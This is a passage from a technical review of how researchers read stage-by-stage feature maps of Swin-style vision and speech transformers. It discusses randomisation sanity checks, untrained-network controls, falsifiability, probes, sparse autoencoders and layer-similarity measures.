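A cell's row also does not show which frequencies its content came from. The attention windows span the whole frequency axis and four steps in time, so even in the first block a token at the bottom of the grid can receive information from the top. By stage 4, a bright cell in a low row may depend on low frequencies, high frequencies, or the contrast between them. The row may still matter because of the residual connections, but the map cannot show how much.

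The text also gives no rule for reducing the channels to one value per cell and reports no map from an untrained network. Sadness is the only emotion it mentions in connection with the figure. Speech usually has most of its energy at lower frequencies, so a happy clip might produce a similar bright region.

The earlier work they cite in support does compare emotions. In *Speech Emotion Recognition via an Attentive Time-Frequency Neural Network* (2022), Lu, Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later study, trained a different kind of network that computes a weight for each group of five frequency bands. They plotted these weights for examples of happy and sad speech, or similar emotions, from three databases. Above about 2,700 hertz, activations were frequent in the happy examples and few in the sad ones.

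This agreement adds little support to the Speech Swin-Transformer figure. As Lu and colleagues note, earlier acoustic research found that sad speech contains less high-frequency energy, and the difference is already visible in their input spectrograms. A map that copied the input would therefore match the earlier findings too. The grid also fits the comparison poorly. Their dividing line is at band 50 of 80, five-eighths of the way up the mel scale. If both models cover the same range of frequencies, this line falls between two rows of the stage 3 map but runs through the middle of a row in stage 4.

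The figure still supports the weaker claim that, for the clip shown, the late maps respond most noticeably at middle and low frequencies. The model also recognised over 75% of the sad clips in IEMOCAP. Its classifier receives only the last stage's output, so that stage must contain information about sadness. These results make it reasonable to ask whether the model uses low frequencies to detect sadness, but they do not show that it does.

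### The sceptical view

A stage map would look organised even if the network had learned very little. Residual connections carry each patch's content forward, so early maps tend to resemble the input, and later stages have coarser grids by design. These two facts are enough to explain why the maps go from sharp to blurred, but a reader who expects a move from detail to abstraction can easily see one there.

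Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, raised a related objection to deconvnet pictures. They compared the deconvnet with guided backpropagation, a method that also traces an output back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way. In a simple network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. It does so because it adds up the filters that responded positively to each patch. For random filters $w$, whose entries have mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, and a patch $y$,

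$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\right]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)$ is 1 for a filter that responds positively and 0 for any other. Each filter alone is noise, but the average of the selected filters points in the direction of the patch, so the sum looks like the patch.

The deconvnet has nearly the same effect without selecting filters directly, because it reuses the positions that max pooling kept, and these tend to be where a filter responded positively. This fits an earlier finding in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), where the deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max pooling. When Nie and colleagues also tested a trained network on a photograph of a tabby cat, the deconvnet picture stayed almost the same whichever class score they traced back.

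This result casts more doubt on the deconvnet pictures than on the hierarchy. Nie and colleagues traced back class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus traced back single channels and printed the original image patches beside the results. If all nine patches for a channel show dog faces, readers can conclude that it responds to dog faces without relying on the deconvnet. In one layer 5 example, however, the patches had little in common, and only the deconvnet pictures suggested that the channel responded to grass in the background.

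Sceptics also question how people interpret the pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, names subjective interpretation as a major limitation of visualisation, since the people who judge the pictures are typically the people who developed the method. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that a vivid picture can make readers feel that they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers who judge pictures by eye may unintentionally choose the ones that fit their idea, and people can see what they already believe in an ambiguous picture. A reading therefore needs to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

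In one example from Lu and colleagues, a clip of tired speech had frequent high-frequency activations, contrary to the pattern they expected. They attributed these activations to the speaker yawning at those moments. That may be correct, but if researchers can explain every exception after seeing it, no picture can count as evidence against the pattern.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim step by step, with the example of neurons that respond to particular features. The right-hand column below applies the same steps to the Speech Swin-Transformer figure.

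| Strength | Claim about neurons | Similar claim about the stage 4 map |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | Stage 4 represents sadness. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, such neurons should exist. | The map of a sad clip should be bright at low frequencies. |
| Average | Disabling these neurons should lower accuracy. | Setting the low-frequency cells to zero should lower the score for sadness. |
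| Strong | Disabling neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, disabling those should do more damage. | Across many clips, removing brighter cells should lower the score for sadness more. If brightness only follows the energy in the input, it should predict the fall no better than that energy does. |

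The very weak claims are too vague to test. The weak ones include a prediction, but it could come true for many other reasons. Only the strong claims come with a rival explanation and a result that would favour it. The reading of the Speech Swin-Transformer figure belongs in the second row.

Leavitt and Morcos also question whether a channel with a clear preference is important to the network. They had previously trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of neurons to respond much more to some classes than to others. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. A network may therefore have a channel that responds to dog faces but not rely on it to recognise dogs.

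Their opening example, about intuition in many dimensions, applies directly to norm maps. Most values drawn from a one-dimensional normal distribution lie near zero, but in many dimensions almost all points lie far from zero, at nearly the same distance. A token made of 768 independent normal values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has an average norm of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. A norm map of pure noise would thus be almost uniform, but min-max rescaling would still stretch it from black to white and create bright spots that a reader could mistake for structure.

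The falsifiability argument shows that a reading lacks support, not that it is false. The sceptical view, that the maps mostly reflect the input and the architecture, is also a claim about networks and has to meet the same standard. It implies that much of a map should remain when random weights replace the learned ones.

### The exploratory view

Leavitt and Morcos accept that a picture can suggest a hypothesis even if it cannot test one, and they do not want researchers to give up visualisation. Zeiler and Fergus had already used pictures this way to improve a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues. The pictures showed that the first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail, and that the second layer contained artefacts caused by moving the first layer's filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and moved them two pixels at a time.

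After the repair prompted by the pictures, the share of photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. This measurement was independent of the pictures. But the new network also had denser connections in three later layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the repair.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested interpretations of saliency maps for networks that play Atari video games. They first collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on such maps, from 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

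They then turned three readings of their own maps into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis named the salient object, what the network had supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. They tested each one by changing the state of the game:

- In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the map was bright over a gap in the wall. This suggested that the network had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the gap should have stayed about equally bright when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. It became dimmer after shifts to the left and brighter after shifts to the right.
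- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the network used the score as a guide. Four ways of altering the score harmed the network's play by different amounts, while the brightness over the score followed nearly the same course each time.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames found only weak and inconsistent correlations between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it.

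Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but cannot explain behaviour without other evidence. Their experiments used attribution maps of convolutional networks, so the results do not apply directly to stage maps. They tested only three hypotheses, chosen partly because they were popular or striking, so the results do not give a failure rate either. The experiments do show that a plausible reading can fail a simple test, and that observers can see a pattern the measurements do not support.

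For sound, *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features* (2019) describes a way to make readings more precise by comparing activations with quantities that audio researchers already understand. These include the separation of harmonic from percussive sound for early layers, and loudness and the rate of note onsets for deep layers. The statement "this channel responds to drum hits" can then be tested by checking how closely the channel's activations match such a quantity. Even a close match would not show that the network uses the information.

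Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that intervention-based methods come closer to the standard of Leavitt and Morcos but still have structural limits. A falsifiable claim based on an intervention would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. A cell in a late stage is a doubtful unit, because setting it to zero can remove much more than the region beneath it. For Speech Swin-Transformer, a cleaner experiment would be to filter the low frequencies out of the recording and compare the fall in the sadness score with the fall after removing the same amount of energy at higher frequencies.

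The exploratory view is easy to accept because it requires only that a map suggest hypotheses. Almost anything can do that, so the maps are useful only if they lead to better hypotheses than researchers would have formed without them. The view also depends on researchers testing those hypotheses, and they did so for only three of the 46 claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues.

### Five questions on which the views part

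The hierarchy and sceptical views predict different answers to five questions. Under the exploratory view, each question stays open until someone has tested the particular model and type of map.

1. Do the maps depend on training? If they display a learned hierarchy, the progression should disappear when random weights replace the learned ones. If they mostly reflect the input and the architecture, much of it should remain.
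2. Do later stages hold more semantic content? The hierarchy view requires this. A sceptic can accept it and still deny that a picture with one brightness per cell displays that content.
3. Does a position in a late map correspond to the same position in the input? Anyone who links a bright low row to low frequencies, or a bright cell to a dog's face, assumes that it does. Attention may have mixed the tokens too thoroughly for that.
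4. Do bright regions affect the prediction? The hierarchy view doesn't strictly need them to, but authors who connect a bright region with sadness or with a dog usually imply it.
5. Do the maps improve readers' understanding? A map can be an accurate drawing of the stage output and still lead people to wrong beliefs about what the network will do.

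## Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

If an untrained copy of a network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, produces the same map as the trained network, the map is not evidence of learning. This comparison is called a randomisation test. Researchers developed it for attribution maps and have argued since then about how to run it.

### Randomising weights and labels

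Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the others unchanged. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so if a map explains how images relate to classes, it should look different from the map for a network trained on the true labels.

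Their largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, which they reset in 17 steps. They also used small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways: rank correlation with the values' signs kept, rank correlation with the signs removed, a structural similarity index (SSIM) that compares small patches, and the correlation between the maps' local edge directions.

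| Map | How the method makes it | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how strongly each pixel affects the class score | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their effect on the class score | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient by the pixel values | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the input remains clearly visible |
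| Guided backpropagation | Computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, but that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, fail. The methods that multiply by the input gave a mixed result. On Inception v3, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers reset several blocks, although the signed rank correlation had dropped to zero almost at once. The bird's outline came from the pixel values, because multiplying a photograph by random numbers leaves much of its outline intact.

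The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Its output closely resembled some saliency maps, most of all those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least in the tests. Since the edges of a bird lie on the bird, a viewer can easily mistake an edge picture for an explanation of the prediction "bird".

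### The debate over the test

A sound method can produce the same map for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so the maps for both networks may highlight it, and it is the right thing to highlight. They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

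They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer differs from the object in the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. For complete digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a convolutional network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while an untrained network's maps covered both.

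The evidence consists of example pictures from tasks designed to produce a difference. It refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether, but it does not show how the method behaves on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both the gradient and guided backpropagation can pass, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement and to the order of the layers. For two patches $A$ and $B$ of the maps, SSIM contains the factor

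$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produces independent noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Pure noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

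Randomising from the output end also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and random layers above them tend to pass strong activations on. Under random weights, a group of weak activations has about a 3% chance of outweighing an equally large group ten times as strong, according to a formula from Binder and colleagues. Residual connections preserve even more of the behaviour. When the researchers reset one late layer of ResNet-34, a convolutional network with such connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore change little, and a method whose maps change a lot may just be noisy. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check for any effect of the weights, but not as a way to rank methods.

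Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. To reduce noise, they averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. This raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods and narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Their other version drops the comparison of two maps. It measures complexity, $\xi$, as the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, and computes

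$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map from the fully randomised network. A positive $q$ means that the values became more disordered. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result.

They also compared randomising the network from the output with randomising it from the input. Accuracy fell to chance after the first reset in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the input. Every method's maps then changed to some degree, including those from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomisation started at the output. The repaired tests were usually more reliable in the researchers' own checks, but none came close to a perfect reliability score. All the experiments used convolutional networks.

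### Results on transformers

Recent work has applied the test to vision transformers, mostly in its original order. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention modules of DeiT-small, a plain vision transformer, from the last block towards the first, and the method's maps for the last block lost their structure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised all the blocks of HiT, a transformer designed for interpretability, and reports large changes in its maps. These maps depend on learned weights, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be uninformative.

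The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation between the two maps' patches was negative, and their brightest tenths of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

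Smooth maps without negative values can easily have a cosine this high even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated maps each have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, their expected cosine is about $1/(1+0.2^2)=0.96$. Norm maps are also never negative, so cosine similarity is a poor choice for them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and edge directions at full randomisation, and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections.

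All these studies test attention or attribution maps. There does not seem to be a published randomisation test for the stage maps of Swin or HTS-AT, and the standard procedure would not work for them without a change. The output of stage $s$ depends only on the image and the weights up to that stage:

$$F_s = F_s(x;\theta_1,\dots,\theta_s)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\theta_s$ is the weights of stage $s$, including the patch embedding or merging that precedes it. Resetting the classifier and the fourth stage of Swin-Tiny would leave the first three maps unchanged, regardless of what they showed. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers, but some of them may come after the stage being tested, and resetting those doesn't affect its map. For stage maps, the randomisation has to start at the input end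 or cover the whole network at once.

### Why an untrained network can print outlines

Swin's first layer multiplies the 48 colour values of every patch by the same matrix $W$, so identical patches get identical tokens. If $W$ has $C$ rows of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the tokens of two patches $y$ and $y'$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Wy-Wy'\rVert^2=C\sigma^2\lVert y-y'\rVert^2$$

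With 96 channels and normally distributed entries, the actual distance is typically within about 7% of the value this formula gives. Similar patches get similar tokens, and patches on opposite sides of an outline get different ones. PyTorch's Swin then normalises each token, which evens out the lengths but keeps many differences in direction. A PCA picture of these tokens should therefore show recognisable shapes. A norm map may show much less, although min-max rescaling will enlarge any small differences in length.

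In an untrained network, the residual connections carry the tokens through the early stages with little change. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice for vision transformers, an attention module in the first stage, which has 96 channels, changes a normalised token by at most about 4% of its length ($0.02^2 \times 96$). The attention weights within a window are also nearly equal, so all 49 tokens receive almost the same addition and remain different from one another. In the last stage, which has 768 channels, the same calculation gives about 31%, so the original patches should be harder to recognise there.

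Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, measured how well untrained networks pick out objects. They summed all channels in each cell to make a map, which looks the same as the mean map after rescaling. They then marked the cells above the map's average and counted a success if the resulting box overlapped the object's true box by at least 50%. The table gives the success rates on ImageNet for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with five stages, when they kept only the first few stages.

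| Stages kept | Trained | Untrained (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 48.2% |

From the second stage to the fifth, the trained network gained 13.5 percentage points and the untrained one 8.5. A row of such maps would seem to show a network gradually locating the object, but most of that progression would appear without training. This is the strongest evidence for the sceptical view of stage maps, although it comes from a convolutional network.

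Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, would deactivate more of the background's channels. Replacing ReLU with some other functions lowered the untrained network's score. But the network scored between 49.3% and 51.0% with three relatives of ReLU that do not set negative values exactly to zero, so exact zeros cannot be essential. Residual connections cannot be essential either, since the untrained network scored 50.8% without them. In a convolutional network, the small sliding filters are enough to tie each value to its place in the image.

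The plain vision transformer gave a different result. ViT-Base scored 50.9% with trained weights and 40.5% with random ones, and on a set of bird photographs it scored 48.6% and 31.9%. Cao and Wu conclude that the effect is specific to convolutional networks. The untrained transformer may have scored 40.5% without finding anything, because many ImageNet photographs have one large object, and a box around the whole image would often count as a success. ViT's lower scores with random weights give some reason to expect Swin's late mean maps to depend on training, but Swin differs from ViT in its local windows and merging steps. The result is also little evidence about norm maps or PCA colours.

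### The control for a stage map

A researcher can run the missing control without training anything:

1. Make at least five untrained copies of the network, using the method that set its weights before training but a different random seed for each copy. Put all the networks in evaluation mode.
2. Run the figure's image through the trained network and all the copies, with identical resizing and cropping. Do the same for about a hundred other images.
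3. Save every stage output after the stage's last block, before patch merging and layer normalisation.
4. Reduce the channels in the same way for every network.
5. At each stage, compute the rank correlation between the trained map and each untrained map on the original grid.
6. Print the untrained maps below the trained ones, with the same rescaling, colour scale and enlargement.

Several untrained copies are necessary because the map from one set of random weights could resemble the trained map by luck. Reading the tokens after layer normalisation would spoil the control. In an untrained network, the layer's scales are normally all 1 and its shifts all 0, so the mean and norm maps would be almost blank. The trained maps would then differ from them only because of where the researcher read the tokens.

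For a map of $n$ cells without ties, the rank correlation is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between cell $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other. Min-max rescaling does not affect ranks, so this number does not depend on how bright the printed pictures are.

Swin-Tiny's last map has only 49 cells. Even if the cells were independent, chance correlations between unrelated maps would have a standard deviation of 0.14. Neighbouring cells are usually similar, which makes chance correlations larger still. A better baseline is the correlation between the trained network's map of one image and the untrained network's map of another. This also accounts for patterns that don't depend on the image, such as a bright centre or dark edges. For an upper reference point, two networks trained separately from different random seeds show how much agreement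 to expect when both have learned.

PCA maps need an extra step because the sign of a component is arbitrary. The researcher can take the absolute value of each correlation, as long as they do the same for the baseline. Single channels are harder to compare because channel 17 of a trained network has no counterpart in an untrained one. If the researcher searched 384 channels for the one that best covers a dog, they must search the 384 channels of each untrained copy in the same way.

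The choice of images also matters. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to a photograph of one dog on a plain lawn, where almost any map will highlight the dog. A photograph of a smooth white mug on gravel is a harder test. If Cao and Wu are right about texture, an untrained convolutional network should highlight the gravel, but a trained network that has learned about mugs may not.

Resetting all the network's weights shows whether the map depends on learning at all. Testing whether it depends on the meaning of the classes requires training another copy on shuffled labels, which takes as much compute as training the original. Such a copy may still learn to detect edges and textures. If its maps look like the original's, the structure in them does not require meaningful labels.

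### What would settle the question

Suppose a figure shows a dog emerging over Swin's four stages. The figure is not evidence of learning if untrained copies of the network produce the same progression and their maps agree with the trained ones about as well as the maps of two separately trained networks agree with each other. The network may still have learned a great deal that this way of drawing its outputs does not reveal.

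The figure depends on learning if the correlations at the relevant stages are no higher than those between different images, while separately trained networks agree well. This has to hold across many images, including difficult ones such as the mug on gravel. If the correlations are high in stage 1 but low in stage 4, the author can attribute the late maps to training, but not the sharp outlines in the early ones. The bright low-frequency region in the Speech Swin-Transformer figure depends on learning only if it is missing or clearly weaker in untrained copies that receive the same sad clip. Even then, the result would show only that training produced the region, not that it represents sadness.

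## Do later stages hold more semantic information?

A map from a late stage can depend on training without carrying semantic information. The hierarchy view is that later stages hold more semantic information, and testing this view requires measurements that don't rely on looking at the maps.

In one strict sense, later stages can't hold more information of any kind. Each stage computes its output from the previous stage's output alone. If $X$ is the photograph, $Y$ the name of the object in it, and $F_s$ the output of stage $s$, then

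$$I(Y;X)\ \ge\ I(Y;F_1)\ \ge\ I(Y;F_2)\ \ge\ I(Y;F_3)\ \ge\ I(Y;F_4)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The pixels already contain everything the network can find out about the dog. What can grow is how easily a simple rule, such as a linear probe or a distance between vectors, can read that information. The rest of this section uses "more semantic" in this sense.

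### Measuring both ends of the progression

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, measured both low-level and semantic information. For low-level information, they computed three properties from each image's pixels: the share of pixels on edges, the balance of red and blue, and the roughness of the texture. For each property, they made one group of the 100 images with the highest values, one of 100 from the middle and one of the 100 with the lowest, giving nine groups in all. They then found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer's vector space and calculated the share that belonged to a group with it. This share would be 15.2% if the images were placed at random.

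The semantic measure uses ManyNames, a set of photographs for which several people each named the object. For 50 photographs and their ten nearest neighbours, it divides the number of names two photographs share by the number of different names the pair received.

They applied both measures to early, middle and late layers of four large models. Two were classifiers: a plain vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that has several stages, as Swin does. The others were DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel.

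In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of neighbours shared a low-level group. This share fell with depth in the two classifiers, stayed high in DINOv2, and reached 51% in iGPT's middle layer. The overlap in names rose with depth in every model except iGPT, where it stayed low and peaked in the middle. The accuracy of linear probes on three other image collections also rose with depth, except in iGPT, where it fell from about halfway through the model.

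These results show that gaining semantic information and losing low-level information are separate trends. DINOv2 gains semantic information with depth without losing low-level information, so a late stage can be rich in both. In iGPT, any gain in semantic information with depth does not last, probably because predicting a pixel depends more on nearby pixels than on what the image shows. The progression therefore depends on the training task, and a result for a Swin classifier may not hold for a Swin trained in another way.

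Mahaut and Baroni compared their figures with chance but not with an untrained network. The missing comparison matters most for the early layers. Random weights roughly preserve the distances between patches, so an untrained first layer should also place images with similar colours close together.

### Low-level information with an untrained control

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did include untrained weights. He probed every layer of a plain vision transformer for two properties of each patch. The first was whether an object boundary crosses it, based on human-drawn outlines. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Random guesses would score about 0.34 because 34% of the test patches contain a boundary. The last column subtracts the untrained score from the trained one.

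| Layer | Trained | Untrained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.232 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.204 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.024 |

Training raises the scores a lot in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last one, where the classifier has apparently discarded information about boundaries. The untrained model's scores rise by 0.2 over the first three blocks, although Sanghavi describes them as flat. Without this untrained control, a reader would wrongly attribute that part of the early rise to learning.

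Finding the outlines people draw also takes some knowledge of objects, because people outline objects and ignore many sharp changes in brightness. This may be why the score peaks in the middle and not at the start.

The second property was the distance from the camera to the surface in each patch. Sanghavi reports a peak at layer 5 for boundaries and at layer 8 for distance, and calls this a spatial hierarchy. But the average error for distance was the same at layers 5 and 8, about 88 centimetres, so the evidence for that order is weak.

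### Features that people can name

Neighbours and probes test properties that a researcher chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round: it finds directions in the activations first, and people name them afterwards. It is a small network that rewrites a token $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

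The encoder scores the token against every entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights and the offset $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers call the dictionary entries features. Only a few can be active at once, so each tends to specialise, which gives researchers a way to choose concept directions without labels.

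*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied such autoencoders to the layers of three plain vision transformers (a classifier, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions). To check whether people could make sense of the features, the researchers drew 640 examples at random from features and single channels for each layer. They rated each as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than channels at every layer. The ratings were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some features stood for things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

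The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer (about 6,600 in total) and sorted them into categories such as colour, line, texture, position and object. Colour and line features were common in early layers, and object features became more common in later ones. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls inside a single patch. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features concern the colour green up to layer 5, round shapes at layer 6, round fruit at layer 8 and Granny Smith apples at layer 9. The paper plots each category's share by layer but gives no percentages.

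The sorting has two weaknesses. The annotators saw the class labels of the images that activated a feature most strongly, which could have led them to label an ambiguous late feature "object". The definitions of "line" and "shape" also require the pattern to lie within one patch, so a late feature that follows a long contour across several patches fits neither definition.

Another experiment in the paper supports some of the labels. Photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the classifier treated graffiti as a sign of a freight car. The researchers removed the feature labelled "graffiti", and did the same for six other classes with similar problems. The average score for distinguishing images of the object from images of only its usual companion rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. Removing mislabelled features would be unlikely to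 give this result.

### Images made to excite a feature

Activation maximisation is an older way to find out what a feature responds to. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the chosen feature becomes more active. For feature $i$ in layer $l$, the method looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_{p} A_{l,p,i}(x)-\lambda\,\text{TV}(x)$$

where $A_{l,p,i}$ is the feature's activation at patch $p$. TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the second term discourages noisy images.

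Ghiasi, Kazemi et al. (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, applied this method to 38 models, including ten versions of Swin. In a plain transformer with 32-pixel patches, the images for early features showed edges and textures, and those for deeper features showed parts of objects and then whole objects. The image for one late feature in CLIP showed what look like skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated the feature most included skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. These things look so different that a shared visual pattern is an unlikely explanation, though the researchers picked the example. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also reports a progression from edges and textures to objects, and its evidence also consists of images that someone has to interpret.

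For Swin, Ghiasi and colleagues present galleries of generated images but no measurements by stage. The images come from the hidden layer inside the MLP, not from a stage map. In the plain transformer they studied most, that layer has 3,072 values per token. When they applied the method to the 768 channels that enter the attention modules, the images were roughly legible in early layers but much less so in deep ones. They think that too many concepts share too few channels there. If Swin behaves the same way, a picture of a single channel from a late stage would mix several concepts, even though the stage has learned each of them.

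### Similarity between layers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, approached the question without naming any features. They measured how similarly two layers arrange the same images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, one makes a table of the dot products between the vectors of every pair of images, and then centres it. If $K'$ and $L'$ are the tables for two layers, their similarity is

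$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K'^{2}_{ij}}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij}L'^{2}_{ij}}}$$

The two tables have the same size even if one layer has 96 channels and the other 768, and rotating the channels does not change either table. The measure therefore suits hierarchical models.

Early and late layers formed distinct groups with little similarity in ResNets, the convolutional networks in the comparison, but were much more alike in plain vision transformers. Residual connections account for much of the similarity in transformers. When the researchers trained a transformer with the residual connections removed from one block, the layers before that block hardly resembled those after it.

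This similarity is possible even if features go from colours to objects, because CKA gives the most weight to directions with a large variance. A layer can keep most of its old content, add information about objects along directions with less variance, and still look similar. CKA measures how much the arrangement changes, but not whether the change concerns meaning.

Mahaut and Baroni repeated the comparison with a newer measure based on nearest neighbours, whose score can depend on which model is used to predict the other. Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best across models, again with iGPT as the exception. Neighbours in the late layers of DINOv2 predicted neighbours in the plain classifier better than the reverse, which fits the finding that DINOv2 retains low-level information that classifiers discard. Representations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the transformers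 but irregularly in ConvNeXt. The smooth progression seen in plain transformers may therefore not occur in every network with stages.

### What the design produces by itself

At later stages of a hierarchical transformer, the grid is coarser, the receptive fields are wider and there are more channels, regardless of what the network learns. Each of these changes can look like an increase in semantic information.

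The coarser grid affects pictures of the feature maps most. Averaging a photograph of a dog down to 7 by 7 squares removes its whiskers without any network. In Swin's last stage, the 768 channels of a cell may still describe the whiskers even though the map is too coarse to show them. Missing detail in a late map therefore does not show that the features have lost it, much less that semantic information has replaced it.

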